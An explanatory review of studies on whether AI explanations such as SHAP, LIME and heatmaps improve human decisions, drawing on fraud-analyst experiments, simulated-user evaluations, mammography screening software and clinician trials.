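Good AI systems make few mistakes, so an experiment with a realistic error rate may include too few errors to measure overreliance. Researchers often raise the error rate, as Cau and Spano did with loans. They may also change the mix of cases, by resampling fraud data to include more fraud or using a set of mammograms with more cancers than a clinic would see.

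Simplified tasks, users or cases can reverse the conclusion about an explanation. In the earlier formula for decisions with two options, the user's accuracy is *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *f* and *w* are the rates at which the user follows right and wrong advice.

Suppose an explanation makes loan officers more trusting, so that they follow correct advice 95% of the time instead of 90%, and wrong advice 75% of the time instead of 60%.

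| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

The explanation helps slightly with the bank's real AI, which is right 80% of the time, but the same explanation does harm in an experiment where half the advice is wrong. It raises users' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 when the AI is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than 75% of the time.

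Results for members of the public in the skin experiment show the same pattern. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. The AI was right on ten of the 12 images, close to its usual accuracy, so the net gain was about 2.9 points, although the overall differences between types of explanation were not significant. If the AI had been right on only six images, the same figures would give a net loss of about 0.9 points.

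An explanation that helps people both when the AI is right and when it is wrong would improve their accuracy whatever the AI's error rate. Heatmaps did this for the Siemens workers, who followed right predictions more often (98.6% with heatmaps, 93.5% without) and wrong ones less often (3.1% with, 13.6% without). The radiologists followed right predictions more often with heatmaps (82.1%, up from 72.4%) but also wrong ones (49.2%, up from 42.3%), so heatmaps would improve their accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. This threshold is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays.

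All these calculations assume that *f* and *w* stay fixed when the AI's accuracy changes, but they may not. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people quickly come to rely too much on a system that performs well and too little on one that performs badly. Officers who notice that half the advice is wrong might become wary and pay more attention to the explanations. If the explanations then raised *f* from 80% to 85% and *w* from 40% to 45%, the officers' accuracy would stay at 70% instead of falling by five points.

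The kind of mistake the AI makes also affects the result. A less accurate AI may make mistakes that are more obvious and easier for people to catch. If researchers instead raise the error rate by selecting more of an accurate AI's failures, those cases may be unusually difficult.

A bank can partly correct for a study's unrealistic error rate by putting its own AI's accuracy into the formula, but only if the study reports *f* and *w* separately, not just the overall share of advice that people followed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its advice. If they reject only the wrong advice, they are right every time. If they follow all the wrong advice and half of the right advice, they are right a third of the time.

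### Fitting explanations into existing work

In most experiments, participants see explanations on a screen that researchers designed for the study, whereas a bank has to add them to its existing software and routines. A bank officer who must open a second program to see the SHAP scores may never look at them.

*Position* surveyed 43 people who had used explainability methods in a recent project. Sixteen (37%) had trouble fitting the methods into their existing workflow or system. Eighteen (42%) didn't know how to check the quality of the explanations, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users. Only seven had evaluated the explanations with a user study.

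Nine of the 43 people had used only models simple enough to understand directly. Excluding them, 13 of the remaining 34 (38%) had trouble with their workflow, almost the same share as among all 43.

Despite these problems, 35 of the 43 respondents said the methods had helped significantly or moderately with their goals. The researchers acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer. Two-thirds of respondents worked at universities, so "workflow" may often have meant a research project. The survey is weak evidence about how often banks or hospitals have the same trouble, but it identifies a problem that an experiment with a purpose-built screen can't detect.

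### Why researchers still need simplified studies

A realistic setting makes it harder to tell what caused a result. If a bank introduced explanations in one branch and the officers there made better decisions, the cause could be the explanations, a new manager or a better local economy. Senoner and colleagues gave every worker the same images, equipment and time limit to rule out differences that would arise in ordinary shifts.

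Simplified studies can also separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers revealed the two in stages and measured what each added to the same person's decision. This control makes the task less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many workplaces don't ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice, and that people who decide beforehand may become anchored to their first answer.

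Simplified studies are also cheaper and easier to repeat. Buçinca and colleagues could rerun both online experiments with new crowdworkers. The Siemens experiment could not have been larger, because it had already used everyone available on one shift. In an experiment, researchers can also deliberately show people wrong advice to see whether they catch it, which would be dangerous with real patients.

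Even simplified studies with people are uncommon. *Position* used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that about 11% included a user study. About 4% simulated one instead. The 11% share is much higher than the share Suh and colleagues found, partly because the two searches covered different papers.

### Testing explanations on simulated users

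A simulation can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose SimEvals, a method in which a machine-learning model replaces the human participant.

The researcher chooses a question that users need to answer, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. They generate many examples, each with the information a participant would see and the correct answer. They train one model on examples that include LIME explanations, another on examples with SHAP scores, and so on, and test each model on new cases. If the model trained with LIME explanations does much better than one trained without explanations, LIME contains useful information for that question.

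Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, for which they used human results from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. The second was to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and the third was to detect the missing-age problem that Kaur and colleagues had planted in their income data. For each of the last two tasks, Chen's team recruited 80 crowdworkers, split into groups of 20.

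| Task and explanation | Simulated users correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output: LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict the output: Anchors (if-then rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output: no explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of a change: LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Judge the effect of a change: SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Judge the effect of a change: GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
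| Judge the effect of a change: no explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data problem: SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Detect the data problem: GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Detect the data problem: LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Detect the data problem: prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation identified the explanations that helped people most on each task. LIME was best for judging the effect of a change, while SHAP and GAM were better for finding the data problem. SHAP did badly on the first task because its scores don't show what would happen if a feature changed.

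Simulated users were much more accurate than people, and small differences among simulated users did not appear among people. For example, SHAP and GAM helped simulated users judge the effect of a change slightly better than no explanation did, but did not help people. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to act only on large differences, and intend the method to screen explanations before a user study, not to replace one.

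Like the upper limit that Guo and colleagues calculate, the simulation measures how useful the information could be, not how well people will use it. It leaves out the display's design and the reader's biases and limited attention. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a trained model can't get the answer from an explanation, people without other knowledge probably can't either, but a model's success doesn't mean that a tired loan officer will notice the same pattern.

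The tests with people were also simplified, since crowdworkers answered set questions about a model and didn't have to decide what to do with its advice. The food experiments suggest that this difference matters, so an explanation that does well in both the simulation and the crowdworker test still needs a trial on real decisions.

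## Two studies of the same fraud analysts with different results

Few researchers have tested explanations on real decisions, and even fewer have repeated the test with the same professionals. Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, helped run two such experiments at a large online retailer. A model there scores the fraud risk of each card payment from 0 to 1,000. With a few exceptions, the system automatically approves payments that score under 500 and declines those over 617. Human analysts review the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

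### The first experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three feature attribution methods with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real payments, and the retailer already knew which were fraudulent. The methods were LIME; TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees; and TreeInterpreter, another method for such models. The screen listed the six features with the largest effects, in green if they lowered the risk score and in red if they raised it.

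In the first of three stages, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation.

| What analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
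| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Half of the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time. When they saw only the score, the analysts worked faster but were barely more accurate than that. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, and Jesus and colleagues listed this among their main findings.

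However, the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, but the observed gains were 5.5 to 8.7 points. Analysts clearly decided faster with explanations than with the payment details alone, but the score without an explanation saved about as much time.

The three methods also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the features they listed for a payment, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, which may be why analysts were less likely to agree that LIME helped them decide faster.

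### What changed in the second experiment

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with the same three analysts, the same retailer and the same explanation methods, but used payments the analysts had not seen before. They changed the design to bring it closer to the analysts' daily work and to measure the explanations' effects more reliably.

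| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent share of payments | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of decisions | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
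| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

The random explanations listed features picked by chance. The irrelevant ones listed details such as the last two digits of an IP address or the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy treats a blocked $20 sale and an approved $2,000 fraud as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used *percent dollar regret*, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would have earned without any mistakes. With the values they chose, it is

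regret = (0.8 × *B* + 3 × *F*) / (4 × *L*)

where *B* is the total value of the legitimate payments that analysts blocked, *F* is the total value of the frauds they approved, and *L* is the total value of all the legitimate payments they reviewed.

The three numbers come from estimates of what each decision is worth. A legitimate sale of value *v* is worth 4*v*, made up of *v* now and an expected 3*v* from the customer's later purchases. If an analyst blocks it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, so the expected cost is 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 3*v* = 0.8*v*. Approving a fraud costs 3*v*, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a fraud costs nothing. (The paper gives the fraud parameter as −3 but adds it in the printed formula, which would make missed fraud reduce the regret. The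 formula above treats it as a cost.)

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. If the analyst makes no mistakes, the eight legitimate sales are worth 8 × $400 = $3,200.

| Mistake | Accuracy | Cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks one legitimate payment | 90% | $80 | 2.5% |
| Approves one fraudulent payment | 90% | $300 | 9.4% |

The two measures also reward different behaviour. To lose as little money as possible, an analyst should decline a payment when approving it has a higher expected cost than declining it. If *p* is the probability of fraud, this happens when 3*p* > 0.8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 21%. To be right as often as possible, the analyst should approve every payment with *p* below 50%.

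At the actual fraud rate, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the second experiment. But if frauds and legitimate payments had the same average value, that person's regret would be (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4), or about 13%, worse than the analysts' in every condition.

The parameters are estimates, based on data and on conversations with the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues varied them and found that their conclusions held.

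### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per payment | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
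| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score alone cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds (p = 0.0001). It also made the analysts more accurate, mainly because they blocked fewer legitimate payments. Their regret hardly changed, because missing fraud costs more than blocking a legitimate payment and they caught about the same share of fraud as before.

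Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. The researchers added 600 seconds for each escalated payment to allow for the senior analyst's work. At the escalation rates in the table, this adds about 35 seconds to the average without the score and 13 seconds with it, which accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on the assumption that an escalation takes ten minutes.

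Adding explanations to the score didn't significantly change regret, accuracy or the escalation rate, but it slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Without the 600-second penalty, the averages would be about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features, so much of the delay may be the time it takes to look at another list.

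Explanations also made the analysts more confident and led them to rate the available information more highly. The analysts said they were sure of their decision for 12% of payments when they saw only the payment details and 24% when they also saw the score. Adding explanations raised this by more than ten percentage points. With the random and irrelevant features, their confidence fell to about the level it had been with the score but no explanation. They also rated the information as worse than when they had only the payment details, although they still had those details and the score. The analysts could evidently tell real explanations from meaningless ones, but they made no better decisions with the real ones.

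LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Analysts who saw it may have made fewer but more expensive mistakes. Each condition used different payments, so the ones shown with LIME may instead have been harder to judge or more costly to get wrong. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the fraud model on its own had a regret of 16.4% on the LIME payments, compared with 10.2% to 13.3% on those in three other conditions.

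### Why the results differed

The score lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues present this contrast as evidence that small design choices can produce misleading results. They changed several things between the experiments, so we can't tell from the results which change mattered, but a rough calculation can test two of the possible explanations.

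The first is the fraud rate. Suppose the analysts in the first experiment had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate payments, but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent. They would have been right about 77% of the time with the details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The 77% nearly matches the result in the second experiment, so the fraud rate can explain why the analysts were more accurate overall. It can't explain why the score helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, because in this calculation the score still lowers accuracy and explanations still seem to restore it.

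The second is the measure, but measuring money instead of accuracy would not have removed the apparent benefit of explanations either. Under the same assumptions, and if frauds and legitimate payments had equal average values, regret in the first experiment would have been about 14% with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations.

The main difference is how much fraud the analysts caught with the score alone, which was 25% in the first experiment and 49% in the second. The option to escalate difficult payments and the analysts' extra experience may have helped in the second. The 25% may also have been partly bad luck, since it came from only 200 payments. An unusually low result with the score alone tends to make any later condition look like an improvement.

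The two studies also disagree less about explanations than they appear to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier study as attributing a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment found clear evidence that explanations improved decisions more than the score alone did. The second experiment also found evidence that explanations took extra time and raised confidence, and that placebo explanations led to similar decisions.

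### What three analysts can and can't show

The three analysts who took part were the only ones available for this work at the retailer, so the results apply directly to the people who would have used the explanations. Adjusting for which analyst made each decision barely changed the differences in time, but with only three analysts, the results provide little evidence about how others would have responded.

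The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could explain part of the time saved with the score. Practice can't easily explain why they then slowed down with explanations, which makes that result more convincing. But among the explanations, the analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that by the time the analysts reached the placebos, they might have learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

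During the experiment, nobody told the analysts how well they were doing. In interviews, they said regular feedback was an important part of their normal work. With feedback, they might have learned when the explanations were worth reading, or that their extra confidence was unjustified.

The explanations may have had an effect even though the more realistic experiment found no significant improvement. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, half as many as in each explanation condition of the first experiment, so the more realistic design measured missed fraud, the most expensive mistake, less precisely. The analysts caught about 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 39% with real explanations, a drop that could be either chance or a serious harm.

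Martin and colleagues recalculated regret as 9.2% with the score alone (90% confidence interval 6.8% to 11.2%) and 9.7% with TreeSHAP (7.8% to 11.6%). Together, these intervals are consistent with TreeSHAP lowering regret by up to about 2.4 points or raising it by up to about 3.4 points. A reduction of 2.4 points would remove about a quarter of the retailer's losses from wrong decisions, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit.

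Martin and colleagues also ran SimEvals on the same payments. The simulated users had a regret of 7.1% to 10.3% with explanations and 9.7% without, and the differences were not significant. This fits the analysts' result but supports it only modestly, because each test used the same small number of payments.

### A later experiment with a random order

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Feedzai, avoided the fixed order. It collected 3,735 decisions from 37 people, who judged cases about payment fraud, credit risk, income and maternal health. Each person saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of SHAP scores, in random order and on an otherwise identical screen. The versions differed in what the calculation substitutes for a feature when it measures that feature's effect.

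None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. Practice probably doesn't explain this because the order was random, which makes it more plausible that explanations also raised confidence in the earlier experiment. People got faster as they reviewed more cases, so practice may well have contributed to the time saved with the score in that earlier experiment.

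The researchers also checked whether formal measures of an explanation's quality predicted people's ratings of it. Explanations that scored better on faithfulness tests did not get higher ratings for clarity or confidence. People were less confident with explanations that concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume these are easier to use.

This study had more participants but was less realistic, because only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts. Its accuracy estimates are also imprecise. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the result for one typical version would be compatible with accuracy from about 73% to 85%.

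### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues list four things that a study needs to show whether explanations are useful in practice:

- the real task, with measures of performance that reflect what the organisation is trying to achieve;
- real data from the place where people will use the explanations;
- real users who know the subject and do the task as part of their job;
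- a sound way to isolate the explanation's effect, with suitable comparison groups, enough data and a valid analysis.

The first three requirements come from an earlier paper, *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020). The anaesthesia study by Lundberg and colleagues didn't meet the fourth, because it lacked an AI-only comparison. Jesus and colleagues included that comparison but didn't meet the first two requirements, because they measured accuracy instead of money and raised the fraud rate to 50%.

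The last two requirements can conflict. Organisations often employ few people who do a given task, and those people have other work. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar, who both worked on the second fraud experiment, recall that the sessions were hard to arrange because analysts had to take time away from their regular duties. A bank with three loan officers could meet the first three requirements and still have too few decisions to detect a worthwhile gain. It could run the test longer, or accept that it will detect only large effects.

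### What the analysts asked for

In the interviews, the analysts wanted explanations to include more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, so they could learn over time when to trust an explanation. They also wanted the system to use the explanations to rearrange the screen and make the relevant details more prominent. In the experiment, the explanation was an extra list in addition to more than a hundred features, so it gave them more to read.

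Martin and colleagues tested a more drastic version of the second idea on simulated users, showing them only the score and the six features in the explanation. With TreeInterpreter, hiding the rest of the payment's details barely raised the simulated users' regret, from 7.1% to 7.2%. With LIME, regret rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. Real analysts might find the reduced screen harder to use than simulated users do. They told the researchers that nearly all of a legitimate payment's features matter about equally, so any short list would leave out things they normally check.

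Chen and Talwalkar argue more broadly that designers should build aids for a particular task instead of applying general-purpose explanations to it. They describe an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. People did better with highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents than with either alternative. These highlights described the documents, not the model. The participants didn't assign reviewers for a living, so this aid still needs to be tested with people who do, as LIME and SHAP were tested with fraud analysts.

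## Explanations and AI advice in hospitals and public agencies

The fraud analysts reviewed past payments, so no customer was waiting for an answer and mistakes cost the retailer nothing. Most experiments on AI in medicine are similar, because doctors judge patients whose diagnosis the researchers already know. Researchers can measure how much this matters in breast cancer screening, because radiologists can read the same images once at work and again in a study.

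### The laboratory effect

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The researchers then compared the radiologists' decisions to recall women for more tests with the decisions made in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

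The mix of cases is one likely reason. About seven women in 1,000 have a cancer at screening, far fewer than in a test set enriched with cancers, and a radiologist who expects many cancers may read differently. Radiologists may also hurry in a test because their mistakes don't affect patients. In six radiology experiments with enriched sets, readers took 9% to 23% less time per case as the session went on.

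The radiologists may also have had less information in the laboratory. According to *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), they had help from detection software in the clinic but not in the experiment. This confound could account for some of the difference.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information equal. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammography examinations from their own past work. Their new decisions agreed fairly well with the old ones, at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a laboratory and 0.72 in their usual clinic. Five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77, so the laboratory added little to readers' ordinary inconsistency. Agreement fell to 0.69 when readers couldn't see a woman's earlier mammograms.

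The readers also tended to do slightly better in the tests than at work, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found. The choice of cases may explain this. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had found in the clinic and ten they had missed, which set the clinical detection rate for these cases at about 50%. A reader who normally finds most cancers would probably catch some of the missed ones on a second look, whether in a test or in the clinic.

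The two studies leave the size of the laboratory effect uncertain, and it may vary with the task. If doctors do perform better at work, an AI has fewer mistakes to correct there than an experiment suggests. An explanation that helps in the laboratory might then correct errors that doctors seldom make with real patients.

### Computer-aided detection in everyday use

The marks that Gur's radiologists saw in the clinic are advice about where to look. They don't show why the software flagged a spot, so they are less than a full explanation. The software's history is still useful here because researchers have followed it from early promise through years of routine use.

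US regulators approved computer-aided detection software for screening in the late 1990s, and some clinics adopted it in the hope of reading mammograms more accurately. In a study published in 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics, seven of which introduced the software during that period. The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after clinics began using the software, as NEJM Clinician reports. False alarms therefore rose by almost a third, or 30 more for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies became 19.7% more common while the rate of cancer detection did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

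Cancer is so rare in screening that false alarms easily outweigh any benefit. This study had about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and radiologists find most cancers without help. Even if the marks had revealed every cancer that radiologists overlooked, they would have caused many false alarms for each one. Showing marks only on request, as Samulski and colleagues did, can reduce this problem.

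The seven clinics chose to adopt the software, so something else about them may have changed at the same time. Their radiologists may also have needed longer to learn which marks to ignore.

Two results from 2008 were more favourable. A team led by a radiologist named Gromet compared a single reader without the software, a single reader with it, and two readers. The software helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial with 31,057 women, found that one reader with the software performed about as well as two readers. Two readers find more small cancers than one, so this suggests that the marks helped. But the trial was designed to test whether software could replace a second reader,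 and it did not include a single reader without the software.

A much larger study then found no benefit from computer-aided detection software. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports no difference in the share of cancers found or of healthy women cleared. Radiologists with the software did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* summarises a commentary in which Fenton argued that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, should stop paying for the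 software.

Fenton's and Lehman's studies did not assign the software at random, but both are large, they cover different periods and kinds of mammogram, and neither found that radiologists became more accurate with the software. If the software's marks have so little value, their absence from the laboratory can't explain much of the difference that Gur and colleagues found, which makes a real laboratory effect more likely.

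### A newer generation of screening AI

Modern AI has done better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women received either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

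| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher detection rate was statistically significant (p = 0.031). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that earlier results from the MASAI trial showed 44% less screen-reading work. It describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

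Based on the figures in the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the number appearing between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may therefore be ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused symptoms. The fall in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure.

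MASAI is strong evidence that a whole system of AI-supported screening can work in practice, but it can't show whether seeing what the AI detected helps radiologists. Like the anaesthesia study by Lundberg and colleagues, the trial didn't test part of the system alone. No group had the AI choose how many radiologists should read each examination without also helping them find cancers. The improvement over the older software could therefore come from a better detector, a better division of work or both.

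### Experiments on explanations with clinicians

Researchers have mostly had to return to experiments to find out what explanations add. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 people saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

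Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

The explanations did contain a warning, because they highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction was unreliable. This is harder than noticing that a highlighted path in a maze crosses a wall. Similarly, in the experiment by Chu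 and colleagues, people went on trusting an age-guessing model whose maps highlighted the background.

With only nine cases each, the clinicians had little chance to learn what the biased model's explanations looked like.

A later experiment with 220 US physicians compared two types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. One was a box around the abnormal area, and the other was a typical image of the disease named in the advice, shown beside the patient's X-ray. Radiologists prepared all the advice and explanations to imitate a good AI. Each physician read eight X-rays, and the advice was wrong on two of them.

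| Result | Box on the X-ray | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on the advice when it was right | 19.0 | 22.7 |

The boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean the boxes improve diagnoses overall if the AI is right more than about 25% of the time.

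The effect of the advice itself was much larger. The researchers chose at random which cases would have wrong advice, so the drop in physicians' accuracy from about 89% with correct advice to 25% with wrong advice shows how strongly the advice swayed them. Boxes also made them quicker to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, or report more confidence in their diagnoses, with one type of explanation than with the other, so a survey would have missed the difference in performance. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type was better than none.

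Experiments comparing AI advice with and without an explanation have tended to find that the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times: alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The improvement from the prediction was significant, but the further 0.8 points with the map were not. The neurosurgeons had already seen the scans twice by then, so that gain could have come from practice.

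*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) used the same three stages with clinicians who estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy had progressed. Predictions reduced their average error, but explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the AI or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose from stage to stage, which might again be due to practice. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others. This would make sense if they were using the explanations to judge each prediction, but they may also have been more careful to begin with.

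Of about 51 studies in the review of medical imaging, only eight had a low risk of bias. One of those eight tested its explanations on people who weren't clinicians.

### Following part of the advice in intensive care

Researchers can usually establish the right diagnosis, but often not the right treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how 24 intensive care clinicians used the AI Clinician, a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and laboratory results. For each state, it estimates which of 25 treatments gives the best chance of survival. Each treatment combines one of five amounts of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

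The clinicians thought aloud as they worked through real patients' records. Explanations made them more confident in their own decisions and led them to rate the AI as more useful, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. Similarly, explanations made the fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions.

Sivaraman and colleagues found four ways of responding to the AI:

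- some clinicians *ignored* it in every decision;
- some *relied* on it, accepting at least part of the recommendation every time;
- some *considered* each recommendation as a whole and either accepted or overruled it;
- some *negotiated*, choosing which parts to follow, change or delay.

A clinician might follow only part of an AI's recommendation, for example by giving more fluid but waiting an hour before starting a vasopressor. An experiment that records only whether people followed the advice can't score this decision well. The formula for accuracy in decisions with two options doesn't apply either, and nobody knows what would have happened to the patient under the full recommendation. The clinician may have combined the AI's estimate with good medical knowledge, or may have split up a treatment whose parts only work together.

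This suggests that a clinician who negotiates needs an explanation that gives separate reasons for the fluid and the drug, and some idea of what happens if one of them has to be delayed. A list of the features that influenced the whole recommendation does not provide either.

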